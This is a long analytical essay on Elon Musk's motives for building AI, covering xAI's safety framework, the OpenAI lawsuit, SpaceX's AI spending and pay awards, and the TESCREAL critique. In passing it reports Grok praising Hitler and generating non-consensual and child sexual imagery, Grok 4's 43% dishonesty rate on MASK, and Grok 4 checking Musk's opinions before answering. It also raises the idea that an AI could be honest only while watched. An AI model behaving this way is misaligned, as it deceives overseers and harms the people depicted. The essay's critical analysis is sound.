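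Unlike some companies' policies, the framework sets measurable limits, but one is surprisingly loose for a company whose mission is truth. To address the risk of losing control of AI, xAI promised to keep a model's rate of dishonesty below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise states as true. Grok 4's rate was about 43%, which is within the limit.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute twice gave xAI an overall D in its index of AI companies' safety practices, while the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, got a C+. Musk had given the institute $10 million, so it had no obvious reason to mark him down. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios reports that it has also created sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. None of these failures could end humanity, but a company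 that can't prevent them has given people little reason to trust it with far more powerful AI.

Several people who could have improved safety at xAI left. Igor Babuschkin, whom Musk had recruited to lead the research, resigned in August 2025 to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety. By February 2026, six of the company's twelve founders had gone. Founders leave for many reasons, including money and exhaustion, so the departures alone are weak evidence about safety. But in February 2026 one former employee told The Verge that safety was a dead organisation at xAI, and another told it that Musk thought of safety as a form of censorship. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job. That approach can work for rockets, where everybody can see a failure, but a flaw in an AI's aims might not show until it was too late to correct.

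Musk had also grown more optimistic. At the launch of Grok 4 he said that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Fortune (2026) reports that he told The Economist that year that "Money won't matter in 2036", since AI and robots would make goods so cheap. Such abundance is a reason to develop AI quickly for the sake of people alive now, whether or not consciousness is rare.

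### The trial and the slowdown

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case reached a jury in April 2026, and Roytburg reports that Musk testified on his first day in court that AI "could kill us all". According to Axios, he argued that the way to prevent this was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Reuters quotes him as explaining that "For profit companies can be socially beneficial", an argument OpenAI could also have made in its own defence.

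Savitt asked why, if OpenAI's model was dangerous, Musk had used it to train xAI's. Musk answered that it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". Before the trial, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said it was "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers described.

The court never examined those risks. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) notes that Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial to become a debate over AI's dangers. She barred Musk's expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from giving his opinion on how likely a catastrophe was, according to The Mendocino Voice. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and she dismissed his claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports.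 The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Musk was sincere. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* quotes Savitt outside the court calling the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said he would appeal.

Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's non-profit arm rather than to himself, which suggests that his motive wasn't simple greed. The request is weaker evidence against rivalry, because paying more than $100 billion and losing its leaders would have badly damaged OpenAI whoever received the money. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A different judge dismissed that case on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

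On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman agreed and promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI, as Anthropic had already done. Musk also backed the call, and his whole response was "Dario is right," as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

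Musk's three-word post committed xAI to nothing. It was also convenient for him, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out, and a slowdown among the leaders would give xAI time to catch up. President Trump soon rejected the idea, and Grech (2026) wrote in *Dario Is Right* on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since. Arguing with the president could have been expensive for Musk, whose rocket company depends on government contracts, so defending the slowdown would have been much better evidence of his convictions than the post was.

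### "It will come anyway"

Musk's main argument for building AI is the one in Altman's first email. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever Musk does.
2. The outcome will be better if a careful builder gets there first, or at least takes part.
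3. Musk would be a careful builder.
4. So he should build it.

The argument for joining the AI race rests on an unstated assumption that joining does not make the race more dangerous. A new competitor hires researchers, buys chips and gives everyone else a reason to cut corners. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *r* if Musk stays out. If he joins, he wins with probability *w*, in which case the risk is *c*. If someone else wins, the risk is *r* + *a*, where *a* is the risk added by the extra competition. Joining lowers the overall risk only if *w*(*r* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *w*)*a*.

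If *r* is Musk's 20%, and he has a one-in-ten chance of winning and would halve the risk if he won, then joining helps only if the added competition raises the risk from anyone else winning by less than about 1.1 percentage points. If he would cut the risk only from 20% to 18%, the limit falls to about 0.2 points. If he is no more careful than the others, any risk added by competition makes joining harmful. The case for joining therefore depends almost entirely on step 3, and xAI's safety record is the best available evidence on it. OpenAI is a discouraging precedent, because Musk helped found it to restrain Google and by 2023 regarded it as another danger that required another company.

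The first step is also weaker than it sounds, because even if AI is bound to arrive eventually, it may not be bound to arrive soon. Bostrom's reasoning implies that even a short delay is worthwhile if people use it to reduce the risk. Musk seems to accept that people can affect the pace, or he would have had no reason to sign the pause letter or support SB 1047.

Musk would have a better argument if he said that he builds AI because a company with its own advanced models has influence over rules and standards, and that he will slow down whenever his competitors do. To be convincing, he would have to adopt stronger safety practices than theirs, let in outside evaluators, and campaign for laws that bind every AI company, including xAI. He briefly did the last of these in August 2024. This kind of argument is respectable, and other AI companies use it, but it supports a company quite unlike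 the xAI of 2025.

### A truth-seeking AI

Musk's other argument, which he gave Dwarkesh Patel, is that an AI devoted to truth would want to understand the universe and would keep humans because they are interesting. He had made this argument to Isaacson in 2023, but said only that such an AI would "probably" want to preserve humanity.

Training an AI to give true answers doesn't guarantee that truth will be its goal. If it learns to give them only to win its trainers' approval, it might stop once it no longer needs that approval. In a small example from July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. xAI soon changed Grok's instructions.

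The last step, from finding humans interesting to protecting them, is open to Patel's objection that the AI might create something more interesting. To keep people alive only because they are interesting, the AI would also have to prefer living people to detailed records of them.

At the trial Musk offered a different version, comparing AI to a "very smart child" whom parents can't control as an adult but can raise with values such as honesty, integrity and being good, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. This repairs the final step of his argument, because a good AI would protect people whether or not they were interesting. But then its goodness keeps people safe, and its curiosity adds little. Children also inherit much of their capacity for affection from ancestors who needed each other, and nobody yet knows how to reliably give a machine the equivalent.

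A more modest argument for truthfulness is that an honest AI is easier to supervise. If it reports its plans and mistakes accurately, people can correct it while they still have the power to do so. This is probably the best way to repair Musk's argument, and safety researchers at many companies would agree with it. It relies on a property that engineers can test, rather than on the hope that curiosity will make an AI friendly. xAI's limit of one in two is far too lax for this kind of supervision.

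### Four explanations

Musk's conduct on AI could reflect the cosmic rationale, rivalry with Google and OpenAI, commercial interest, or a wish to be in control. If he is acting on the rationale, he should make sacrifices for safety no matter who is ahead. If he is acting out of rivalry, his concern about safety should rise when a competitor leads and fall when he does. Commercial interest would lead him to choose whatever makes his companies more valuable, and a wish for control would lead him to join projects he can run and leave those he can't.

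The table gives a judgement on whether each episode counts for or against an explanation. A dash means that it makes little difference.

| Episode | Cosmic rationale | Rivalry | Commercial interest | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, 2014 | for | for | – | – |
| OpenAI as a non-profit, 2015 | for | for | against | – |
| Demand to control OpenAI, 2017 | – | – | for | for |
| Pause letter and xAI, 2023 | – | for | for | for |
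| Refusal of OpenAI shares, 2023 | – | for | against | for |
| Support for SB 1047, 2024 | for | – | against | against |
| xAI's safety practices, 2025–26 | against | – | for | – |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI, 2024–26 | for | for | for | for |
| "Dario is right", 2026 | for | for | for | – |

The lawsuit and the post about Amodei, which get most of the attention, are almost no help in determining whether Musk acted out of fear for consciousness or as a competitor, because either motive could have led him to do both.

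Musk's refusal of shares in OpenAI is more informative. Isaacson reports that Altman offered Musk a stake in OpenAI's for-profit company in February 2023, and that Musk declined. Musk testified that an offer to let him buy stock "felt like a bribe". OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, so even a small stake would have made him a lot of money. Someone who wanted only profit would have taken it, but Musk preferred to start a new company that he would run himself.

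Savitt suggested at the trial that Musk's fears about safety sharpened whenever somebody else was in charge. That fits 2014 and 2023 well, but it doesn't explain why Musk gave his starkest warning of 2017 while he was trying to take over OpenAI, or why he supported SB 1047 when xAI was growing fast. In both cases he was asking governments to regulate work that he was leading or hoped to lead, which is the best evidence that his concern is real.

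The poor safety practices at xAI are the best evidence that the concern doesn't govern Musk's decisions. At his own company, he didn't have to persuade a board, a partner or a governor. He could have published the framework on time and set a stricter limit on dishonesty while slowing down only slightly, which would have been well worth it by Bostrom's reasoning. Ordinary commercial haste is an easier explanation for the failure.

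A desire for control explains the events of 2017 best, but sincere belief in the rationale could produce the same behaviour. If Musk believes that consciousness is at stake and that he is the only person he can trust with it, he has a principled reason to demand control. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether he would accept enough control to protect safety without permanent power. Altman testified that Musk said he needed control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract that said so. Altman is an interested witness, but the "Honest Thoughts" email supports him. It says that Musk claimed not to want to control the final AGI, yet had shown in the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him.

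Musk may have distrusted a contract that would bind him in circumstances nobody could foresee. But his refusal is hard to reconcile with his own fear of "one mind" ruling the world, because that fear applies to any single person, even one with good intentions, and to his children after him.

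## What SpaceX's accounts and pay awards show

At SpaceX, Musk has the control he failed to get at OpenAI. The Class A shares SpaceX sold to the public carry one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which Musk owns, carry ten. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would hold 82.3% of the votes after the offering if the banks managing the sale took up their full option on extra shares, which SpaceX later announced they had done. That is enough for him to choose every director.

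SpaceX's spending is therefore unusually good evidence of what Musk wants, and it takes a great deal of money, unlike a social media post. But he still needs outside investors and paying customers, so the spending also reflects what they will support.

### Spending by segment

The table gives SpaceX's capital spending, or spending on lasting assets such as launch pads, satellites and data centres. The Space segment covers rockets, Connectivity is mostly the Starlink internet service, and AI covers data centres, Grok and X. SpaceX published the figures up to March 2026 in its prospectus of 1 June. The second-quarter figures come from SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) and ICT Business, and the third-quarter figures come from Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

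| Period | Space ($ million) | Connectivity ($ million) | AI ($ million) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,497 | 2,455 | 463 | 10% |
| 2024 | 2,032 | 3,498 | 5,633 | 50% |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 4,178 | 12,727 | 61% |
| January–March 2026 | 1,052 | 1,332 | 7,723 | 76% |
| April–June 2026 | about 1,200 | about 1,400 | about 15,830 | 86% |
| July–September 2026 | about 3,200 with Connectivity | see Space | about 16,400 | 84% |

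The first three rows include spending by xAI from before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX recast its past accounts as though they had always been one. It did the same for X, which xAI had bought in March 2025. Businesses that SpaceX didn't yet own spent the $12.7 billion on AI in 2025. SpaceX itself invested about $8 billion that year, split almost evenly between rockets and Starlink. The 61% is AI's share of the companies' combined spending, and only the 2026 figures reflect the choices of a single company.

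SpaceX does not appear to have diverted money from rockets to AI. Capital spending on the Space segment more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was 39% higher than a year earlier. The segment's share of total capital spending fell because spending on AI grew much faster.

The table also leaves out research spending, including the $3,004 million SpaceX spent in 2025 on developing Starship, the rocket it wants to send to Mars. Together with the Space segment's capital spending, that comes to $6.8 billion, a little over half of what SpaceX spent on AI assets, although a full comparison would add AI research too. Without the Starship spending, the Space segment would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion that year instead of losing $657 million.

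That is a serious commitment from a company whose existing rockets carry more than 80% of the mass the world sends to orbit. But Starship also has commercial uses. SpaceX needs it to launch bigger Starlink satellites and, later, satellites carrying AI computers. According to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026), the first Starship mission to earn revenue carried 26 Starlink satellites.

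At the planned price of $135 a share, the public offering would have raised $75 billion, and the banks' option to buy more shares would have raised another $11 billion. In its summary of how it would use the money, SpaceX listed AI computing first, then rockets and launch sites, then satellites. The summary did not mention the Moon or Mars, though better rockets would help people reach both.

### Renting computers to rivals

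Much of this AI spending now supports other companies' AI. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use about 325,000 Nvidia processors at its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis. Anthropic is to pay a reduced fee for the first two months, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The full fee comes to $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

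Google and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, have since also become customers. Sriram reports that AI revenue rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out computing capacity. *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026), from the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, describes SpaceX as fast becoming a business that rents out computers "with a space business attached".

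The rentals fit poorly with the idea that SpaceX builds data centres so that Grok can uncover the nature of the universe. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, and whoever rents the computers decides whether to use them for science or for something else, such as writing advertisements. Musk also now sells Google computing power for AI, though he helped found OpenAI to keep Google from dominating the field.

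SpaceX says it has enough capacity left for its own models and could take back the capacity it rents out if needed. Renting out spare computers is sensible for a company that expects to want them later. According to the prospectus, Grok-5 is in training at Colossus II, so SpaceX hasn't given up on its own AI.

### What Musk must do to be paid

SpaceX has granted Musk two awards of Class B shares, with conditions that come almost directly from the mission. The table lists the terms from SpaceX's prospectus, with values calculated at $135 a share.

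| | Mars award | Computing award |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1,000,000,000 | 302,072,285 |
| Value at $135 a share | $135 billion | $41 billion |
| Market-value targets for SpaceX | 15, each covering about 66.7 million shares | 12, each covering about 25.2 million shares |
| Other achievement | a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants | data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year |
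| Employment | Musk must still work for SpaceX when its board certifies the result | the same |

Musk will own the Mars shares outright only if SpaceX both meets market-value targets and builds a colony. If it met all 15 targets but built no colony, he would get none of the shares. If it built the colony after meeting ten targets, he would get two-thirds of them.

The colony is a very distant prospect. Musk is 55, and would be 95 if it took 40 years to reach a million people. To grow that fast, Mars would have to gain an average of 25,000 people a year. The planets line up for an efficient journey only about every 26 months, so about 54,000 people would have to leave in each departure season, or fewer if children were born on Mars. With 100 passengers on each ship, that would take more than 540 ships a season, not counting ships for cargo.

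The computing target of 100 terawatts is no easier to reach. SpaceX measures computing capacity by the power it uses, and its two Colossus sites together provide about one gigawatt, so the target is about 100,000 times as much. It is also about five times the rate at which humanity now uses energy. SpaceX estimates that launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year would mean lifting about a million tonnes into orbit, compared with the 2,213 tonnes it lifted in 2025. At the same weight per unit of power, 100 terawatts would take about a billion tonnes.

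Rockets from Earth could hardly carry so much, which helps explain SpaceX's interest in the Moon. The company intends to build an electromagnetic launcher there that could throw cargo into space without rockets. If factories on the Moon made most of each satellite, earning the computing award would depend on settling the Moon, at least with machines.

Musk can already vote the shares in the awards, so he benefits from them before he meets any of these conditions. By a rough count from the share numbers in the prospectus, they carry about a fifth of all votes in the company. They add to his control, though he would have a large majority without them. The directors who must certify the results also owe their seats to him, but this matters less because it would be hard to falsely certify a city of a million people.

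The awards offer Musk more than three times as many shares for settling Mars as for computing, though SpaceX's capital spending goes overwhelmingly to AI. The awards are some evidence that he cares about Mars, because he controls the company and could probably have obtained shares on much easier terms. But someone who wanted only to look committed might also choose a grand condition that he would probably never have to meet, especially if he could vote the shares in the meantime.

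The market-value targets probably matter more from year to year than the colony target. Musk can raise SpaceX's value now by selling computing, whereas an expensive colony could lower it. The employment condition also gives him a personal reason to hurry, because a colony that reached a million people after his death would earn him nothing. Someone who cared only about preserving consciousness would value that colony just as much.

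The achievements also don't match the aims exactly. A colony can be permanent without being self-sufficient. People have occupied research stations in Antarctica continuously for decades, but they couldn't survive there for long without supplies. Musk could therefore earn the Mars award with a colony that wouldn't long outlast Earth, which would not meet the preservation aim. The computing award has no condition about consciousness or discovery, so data centres would satisfy it even if their machines weren't conscious and discovered nothing.

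### Will AI pay for Mars?

In his February memo on the purchase of xAI, Musk argued that data centres in space would pay for bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars. This is SpaceX's best explanation for why a company devoted to settling planets spends so much on computers. If the argument is right, AI spending today is a step towards settlement, even for someone whose only aim is preservation.

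SpaceX has already used one business to pay for another. Starlink's segment made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, more than enough to cover the research on Starship. AI could pay for a great deal if it became similarly profitable on a larger scale. According to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026), the company's finance chief expects its annual recurring revenue to reach about $100 billion by the end of 2026. Five per cent of that would be $5 billion, more than the Space segment's capital spending in 2025.

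So far, however, the money has flowed the other way. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, more than Starlink earned. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that Starlink was still the only profitable part of the company in the second quarter of 2026, while AI lost $1.26 billion. AI made an operating profit in the third quarter, but SpaceX spent more than twice the segment's revenue on new AI assets. The whole company used $10 billion more cash than it brought in, according to Hargreaves Lansdown.

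SpaceX will probably spend its AI earnings on AI for some time. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that SpaceX expects to add 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, and puts the cost of each gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, which would bring the total to $300 billion to $500 billion. Hargreaves Lansdown doubts that SpaceX can build so much in a year, and thinks that on an optimistic view the company could fund itself by 2028.

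All of this revenue comes from data centres on the ground, so it tells us little about whether computing in space would pay. SpaceX expects to start launching AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest. In the prospectus, SpaceX gives investors several specific reasons to doubt the plan:

- Nobody has ever operated AI data centres in orbit, and broken parts would be hard to repair.
- The satellites would wear out before the computers inside them, so SpaceX would have to replace working computers.
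- AI satellites make economic sense on a large scale only if SpaceX can reuse the whole of Starship.
- SpaceX would need far more AI chips than it can now obtain, and its own chip-making project might fail.
- Cheaper energy on Earth, perhaps from nuclear power, could remove the advantage of solar power in space. So could slower growth in the demand for AI.

To carry settlers to the Moon or Mars, Starship must refuel in orbit, which SpaceX had never tried at the time of the filing. SpaceX also warns that its projects there could be "delayed, modified, or cancelled", and might not make much money for a long time even if they succeed. That last warning matters most for the preservation aim, because it means someone must be willing to keep paying for Mars after AI becomes profitable.

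SpaceX doesn't plan to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so its profits should stay in the company. But it could reinvest them in more data centres, which might well earn a better return than a city on Mars. Musk has the votes to insist on Mars, and the larger pay award gives him some reason to. A later chief executive might not do the same.

### What the spending fits

A funder whose aim was preservation would want SpaceX to work on whatever a settlement needs to survive without Earth, such as growing food, recycling air and making spare parts. Starship is a necessary first step, but reaching Mars wouldn't by itself make a settlement independent. Work on survival without Earth has few paying customers, so heavy spending on it would be much better evidence of the cosmic rationale than spending on data centres. The segment figures don't separate any spending on this work from the rest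 of the Space business.

The spending fits the expansion aim better than the understanding aim, provided that AI is conscious or will pay for settlement. Musk may believe either. It could also serve the understanding aim, but SpaceX's reliance on renting computers to other developers weakens that interpretation.

An ordinary bet on a large market explains the same spending with fewer assumptions. SpaceX estimates that its potential markets are worth $28.5 trillion a year, of which AI accounts for $26.5 trillion and space for only $370 billion. Such estimates are usually generous, but anyone who believed this one would put most of their money into AI, even if they had no interest in space. Google also builds enormous data centres, and it has no plan to settle Mars. SpaceX has also bought Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers and has no obvious connection to extending consciousness,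 after obtaining an option to do so for $60 billion in shares. That is nearly three times the combined capital spending of SpaceX's three segments in 2025.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that SpaceX's shares had fallen by about half from their peak, and that capital spending was one of investors' main worries. Musk kept increasing that spending, so he was not simply giving shareholders what they wanted that summer. Concern for the future of consciousness could explain his persistence, but so could an expectation that AI would make SpaceX the most valuable company in the world.

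## Do founders who share the premise agree on AI

SpaceX's spending on AI makes sense as an ordinary bet on a large market. But some critics of the technology industry think one vision of humanity's cosmic future inspires both the private space programmes and the race to build AI, and that Musk is only its most famous believer. If they are right, we would expect other founders who want to fill space with life or minds to treat AI much as Musk does.

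The best-known version of this thesis comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the longtermist movement and wrote the Salon article on Musk and Bostrom. In "The TESCREAL Bundle," published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they argue that the goal of building AGI grew out of a cluster of futurist ideologies with roots in eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children.

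### Seven ideologies, one acronym

TESCREAL stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants people to use technology to radically improve their bodies and minds;
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s and expects intelligence and growth to expand without limit;
- singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses us;
- cosmism, which in its modern form hopes that posthuman minds will spread through space and re-engineer it;
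- rationalism, a community around the blog LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning and has long worried about AI;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres recalls that they kept interrupting their draft to list the movements each person belonged to. Bostrom, for example, had ties to nearly all seven. A label for overlapping groups doesn't show that the groups act as one, so the argument depends on the evidence behind it.

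*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, describes three kinds of evidence: writings by leading figures in the AGI movement, journalists' investigations of money and connections between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. From these, Gebru and Torres conclude that the seven movements share ancestors and members, promise utopia while warning of apocalypse, tolerate discriminatory attitudes, and have great influence in the technology industry.

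Personal connections link these ideas. Ben Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI before writing a cosmist manifesto in 2010, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "AGI". The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists who funded several AI organizations. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's backing for DeepMind after a Singularity Summit in 2010. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, later gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

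Some of these links are weaker than they look. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI. It is also impossible to tell from an investment alone why someone made it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter asking for a pause. He may have invested to make AI safer, to profit from it, or both.

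Gebru and Torres make a causal claim as well as a historical one. Jaiswal quotes them as writing that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", though they add that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. Torres goes further in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, describing the bundle as "what sparked the race to build AGI in the first place". *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, repeats that the race emerged from this movement.

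The claim about how the race began is plausible, because DeepMind's founders found early investors among people who took superhuman AI seriously when most researchers thought it was a fringe idea. Showing that the same beliefs drive the race today is much harder. Microsoft, Google and Meta are competing for customers, and they would almost certainly keep developing AI even if every transhumanist and longtermist lost interest.

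Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument for building narrower systems, which would hold even if they were wrong about the history. Engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do, but a system meant to do any task has no defined job, so nobody can design a complete set of tests for it. In 2022 Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise research and solve mathematical problems, among other things. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users got the model to write authoritative-sounding nonsense.

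### Replies to the thesis

Brennan accepts in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with present knowledge would kill everyone and wants research to stop indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks it will be the most beneficial invention in history. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except the principles of liberal democracy.

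Brennan objects that Torres treats these background assumptions as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. On Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts, such as whether AI might cause extinction within 30 years. Anyone who thought so would make AI a priority, while others would worry more about climate change.

Gebru and Torres come close to conceding part of this in their Truthdig conversation. Gebru says that people in the second half of the acronym needn't be transhumanists, and suggests that all seven movements share the wish to maximise some kind of utility. Torres then points out that transhumanists, effective altruists and longtermists don't have to be utilitarians. If both are right, neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is common to all seven movements, and only history and membership connect them.

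Gebru also recalls someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence should outweigh everything else because so many people could live in the future. Brennan replies that hardly anyone now works on AI for that reason, because people who work on it usually expect superintelligence soon and consider the danger substantial. Musk's own 20% estimate supports Brennan's point.

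The charge about eugenics is serious where it concerns what people in these movements now say about race and intelligence. It is weaker as an argument about AI risk, because whether a machine might escape control doesn't depend on who first made the claim. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think this ancestry undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals people intend. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued in a 2023 essay that the TESCREAL account resembles a conspiracy theory and neglects transhumanism's left-wing tradition.

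### Salvation by technology

The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among tech billionaires. It reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, it is profitable for those who sell the technology, and it promises to free people from all limits, including death. Becker spends less time than Gebru and Torres on where these ideas came from and more on whether the promises could come true.

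Mars does badly on that test. It has almost no air, dangerous radiation and toxic soil, and Becker argues that Earth would be more livable than Mars even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He also objects to Bezos's argument that people must move into space to keep increasing their energy use. He says steady growth would soon exhaust the energy available there too.

A rough calculation supports him. If energy use grew by 3% a year, humanity would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's entire output in about 1,000. Settling the solar system would postpone the limit by about 700 years. In roughly 2,600 years, humanity would need 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, the figure that Truthdig takes from Toby Ord for a civilisation using the energy of the whole universe. Nothing can travel fast enough to collect that much energy in that time.

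Becker's criticism is better evidence against the plans than against the founders' sincerity, because people can believe in an impractical scheme. Even if settling Mars is as hopeless as he thinks, that doesn't make AI any less useful or dangerous.

Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a professor of religion and science at Wesleyan University, finds the same promise of salvation in SpaceX's mission. In Nautilus' *The Race to Colonize Mars Perpetuates a Dangerous Religion* (2023), she calls a future among the stars "perfectly admirable" under many conditions. She worries about "the day-to-day operations", which she thinks grand aims such as saving humanity and spreading consciousness tend to hide. She doubts that humanity ever asked Musk to save it, and wants many more people to have a say in what happens on Mars.

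One of her examples is Starlink's terms of service, in which customers agree to treat Mars as a "free planet" beyond the authority of any government on Earth. The clause shows how a cosmic ambition can appear in an everyday contract, but she overstates when she says that nothing regulates companies in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their companies' activities there, and Starlink's terms can't override it.

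Calling the mission a religion doesn't settle whether it is true or good. Brennan answers a similar charge from Torres by observing that atheists have long found purpose in improving the world and that this isn't sinister. Rubenstein's point about concealment is more useful because we can check it. If lofty aims distract people from conduct, we would expect founders to talk about the cosmos most when people question their conduct. Musk did so twice in 2021, when politicians attacked his wealth. However, SpaceX disclosed its losses on AI and its doubts about Mars in the same prospectus as its mission, which suggests it wasn't using the mission to hide them.

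### What the founders say and do

Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Musk started SpaceX. He wants a trillion people to live in the solar system, mostly in enormous rotating habitats, because there would be a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins among them. Musk gives a similar reason for wanting more minds, but Bezos talks about the number of people rather than consciousness. At a conference in Turin in October 2025, Bezos predicted that millions would live in space within a couple of decades, mostly by choice, since robots could do the necessary work more cheaply.

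Bezos has shown little of Musk's fear of AI. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said AI was more likely to save humanity than destroy it. Amazon, where he is executive chairman, has invested billions in Anthropic. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, a start-up with $6.2 billion in funding to develop AI for engineering and manufacturing in fields that include spacecraft.

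Sam Altman's statements about the cosmos are briefer. In a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans, he hoped that AGI would help humanity flourish as fully as possible in the universe. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's wish to make AGI "an amplifier of humanity" while navigating "massive risks". In "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay, Altman imagined people starting to colonise space a year after AI had solved high-energy physics. He sees AI as making space settlement possible, whereas Musk first wanted to settle space for other reasons.

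Altman has gone back and forth on how cautious to be about AI, and his hopes for space do not explain the changes. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and in 2023 he asked the US Senate to license the most powerful systems. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI would be disastrous. In September 2026 he backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

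Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. *A techno-pessimist manifesto*, a sarcastic reply, quotes his claim that the world's population could easily reach 50 billion, and "then far beyond that as we ultimately settle other planets". He expects this larger population to produce scientists, artists and visionaries, much as Bezos does.

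According to Mother Jones, Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. The firm campaigned against SB 1047, the California safety bill that Musk supported in 2024. In 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes politicians who want strict AI rules and has more than $100 million in commitments. OpenAI's Greg Brockman also donated to the fund.

The fifth founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, which develops chips for AI. He announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes the movement as a "cultural counterforce" to people who want less growth or fear AI.

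| Founder | What should spread | View of AI | Conduct on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | the light of consciousness | could kill everyone; governments should regulate it | signed the pause letter, backed SB 1047, built xAI |
| Bezos | a trillion people | more likely to save humanity than destroy it | co-leads an AI start-up |
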